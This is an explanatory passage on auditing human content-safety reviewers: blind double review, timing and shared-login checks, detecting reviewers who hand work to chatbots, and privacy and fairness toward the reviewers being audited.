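The auditor can have two experts judge each sampled case separately and send disagreements to a third. The Houston laboratory does something similar with bullets and cartridge cases. It sometimes hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second, and the two discuss any difference only after a manager has reviewed both results. If the experts didn't write down their answers before talking, a confident colleague could settle the question before the second expert had formed a view.

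Some cases will still have no clear answer, and the auditor should say how many. Suppose experts remain split on 15 of the 42 apparent errors in the example above. The error rate is 5.4% if the reviewers were right in all 15 and 8.4% if they were wrong in all of them. Reporting only the higher figure would penalize reviewers for defensible decisions.

Frequent disagreement may also mean that the company's rules are vague. If experts disagree about whether to report a threat that gives no date, managers need to settle the rule before they blame reviewers for breaking it.

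### Did the named person do the work?

An audit of Reviewer 14's decisions shows little about the reviewer's competence if someone else made them, or if nobody read the conversation. The easiest check is whether the reviewer had time to read it. If the Polish conversation is 3,000 words long, reading it at 250 words a minute takes 12 minutes. In 40 seconds, Reviewer 14 could have read about 170 words.

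Cigna had the data for such a check. ProPublica reports that the company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had handled through its rapid refusal system. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Over 40 eight-hour working days, that would be less than ten seconds per claim, even if the doctor did nothing else. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Each batch would appear in a log as a burst of decisions with nearly identical timestamps.

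A short visit doesn't always mean neglect, though. In Amroze and colleagues' study, clinicians who didn't go straight from the alert to the patient's record typically kept the alert open for only 15 seconds, but some opened alerts between appointments and may have come back later. Of the 799 alerts, 208 led to action within five minutes, another 330 did by the end of the next day, and 261 led to none. An auditor who checked only the first five minutes would have missed more than half of the responses.

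People also work under each other's names. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked medical staff whether they had ever used a colleague's password. Of 299 respondents, 73% said they had, including every resident doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Security threat*. This doesn't show how often they did it, and people who had done it may have been more likely to answer. At another hospital, staff interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* said they did it because they were short of time or couldn't find a free computer.

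The auditor can look for shared accounts by comparing logins with the shift schedule and checking whether any account was in use in two places at once. Faster logins and more computers might prevent more sharing than a stricter policy would, if the interviewed staff were right about the causes.

### Did the reviewer ask a chatbot?

A reviewer may also hand the work to an AI, as some contractors on OpenAI projects did. The first estimates of how common this is came from studies of people doing small paid tasks online. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, had used language models to summarise a text.

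Telling people not to use AI helped only partly. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 720 people on another platform, Prolific, a similar task. Estimated AI use fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers asked people not to use it and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

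Newer results vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm who had used it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed AI use. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey admitted using AI to answer parts of it.

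*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on OpenAI projects check each other's work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

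The rates of AI use among online workers can't be applied to safety reviewers. AI use would probably be harder to detect among reviewers, because someone who clicks "close" leaves little writing to examine. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. Blocking copy and paste removes that evidence, and on Mechanical Turk it also lowered the quality of the answers.

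The auditor could also try test cases on popular chatbots and seed the queue with those the chatbots get wrong, such as a Polish idiom that they mistake for a threat. A reviewer who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a chatbot, when colleagues don't, may be relying on it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If an AI's labels are wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer changes only 1% of all labels, the reviewer must have accepted at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. The review has then added little, though the comparison doesn't show whether the reviewer asked a chatbot, trusted the labels or clicked without reading.

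It is sometimes fine for reviewers to use AI. A company could provide an approved tool, like the assistant at the university security centre, and record when reviewers use it. Reviewers would then have less reason to paste private conversations into an outside chatbot.

Reviewers who avoid AI may still review dishonestly. One contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst ones. The log would correctly show that a human had decided, and the timing might look normal. Seeded cases or blind re-review would be more likely to expose this behavior.

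### Privacy and fair treatment

Every re-review shows another person a private conversation. If two experts each review a sample of 384 cases, that adds 768 readings, including some of conversations about suicidal thoughts or family secrets. An auditor can reduce the intrusion by using the smallest adequate sample, keeping it within the safety team and deleting working copies afterwards, though the experts may still need to see names and places.

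Reviewers have privacy interests too. The auditor needs to know when they opened a case, what they looked at and when they decided. Recording every keystroke would reveal much more about them and add little to the audit when they make a decision with one click.

Weak evidence can also lead to false accusations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviewers secretly use AI, and that a test identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 40 reviewers who use AI and 95 who don't, so about 70% of those flagged are innocent. Velutharambath and colleagues raise this concern about online workers, and report that 17 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use had rejected workers' submissions. A flag should lead to a conversation or a supervised test before any penalty.

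An ordinary error rate can be just as unfair. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers are each wrong in 6% of matched cases and 18% of mismatched ones. On the day shift, 10% of cases are mismatched, so the day reviewer is wrong 7.2% of the time. At night, 60% are mismatched, so the night reviewer is wrong 13.2% of the time. A ranking by error rate would put the night reviewer near the bottom because of the company's routing and coverage.

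Reviewers who expect such a ranking may refuse night shifts or avoid difficult cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career when their employer measures speed. Passing on a case outside their expertise should not harm a reviewer's career either.

For each error, the auditor should ask whether a qualified reviewer with the whole conversation and enough time would have decided differently. If so, the auditor should find out why the case didn't get that kind of review. In the Polish case, a qualified speaker was on duty that Thursday afternoon, but the software had not recorded the language. The auditor can fairly ask Reviewer 14 why they spent only 40 seconds on the conversation, but the company has to fix the missing language label.
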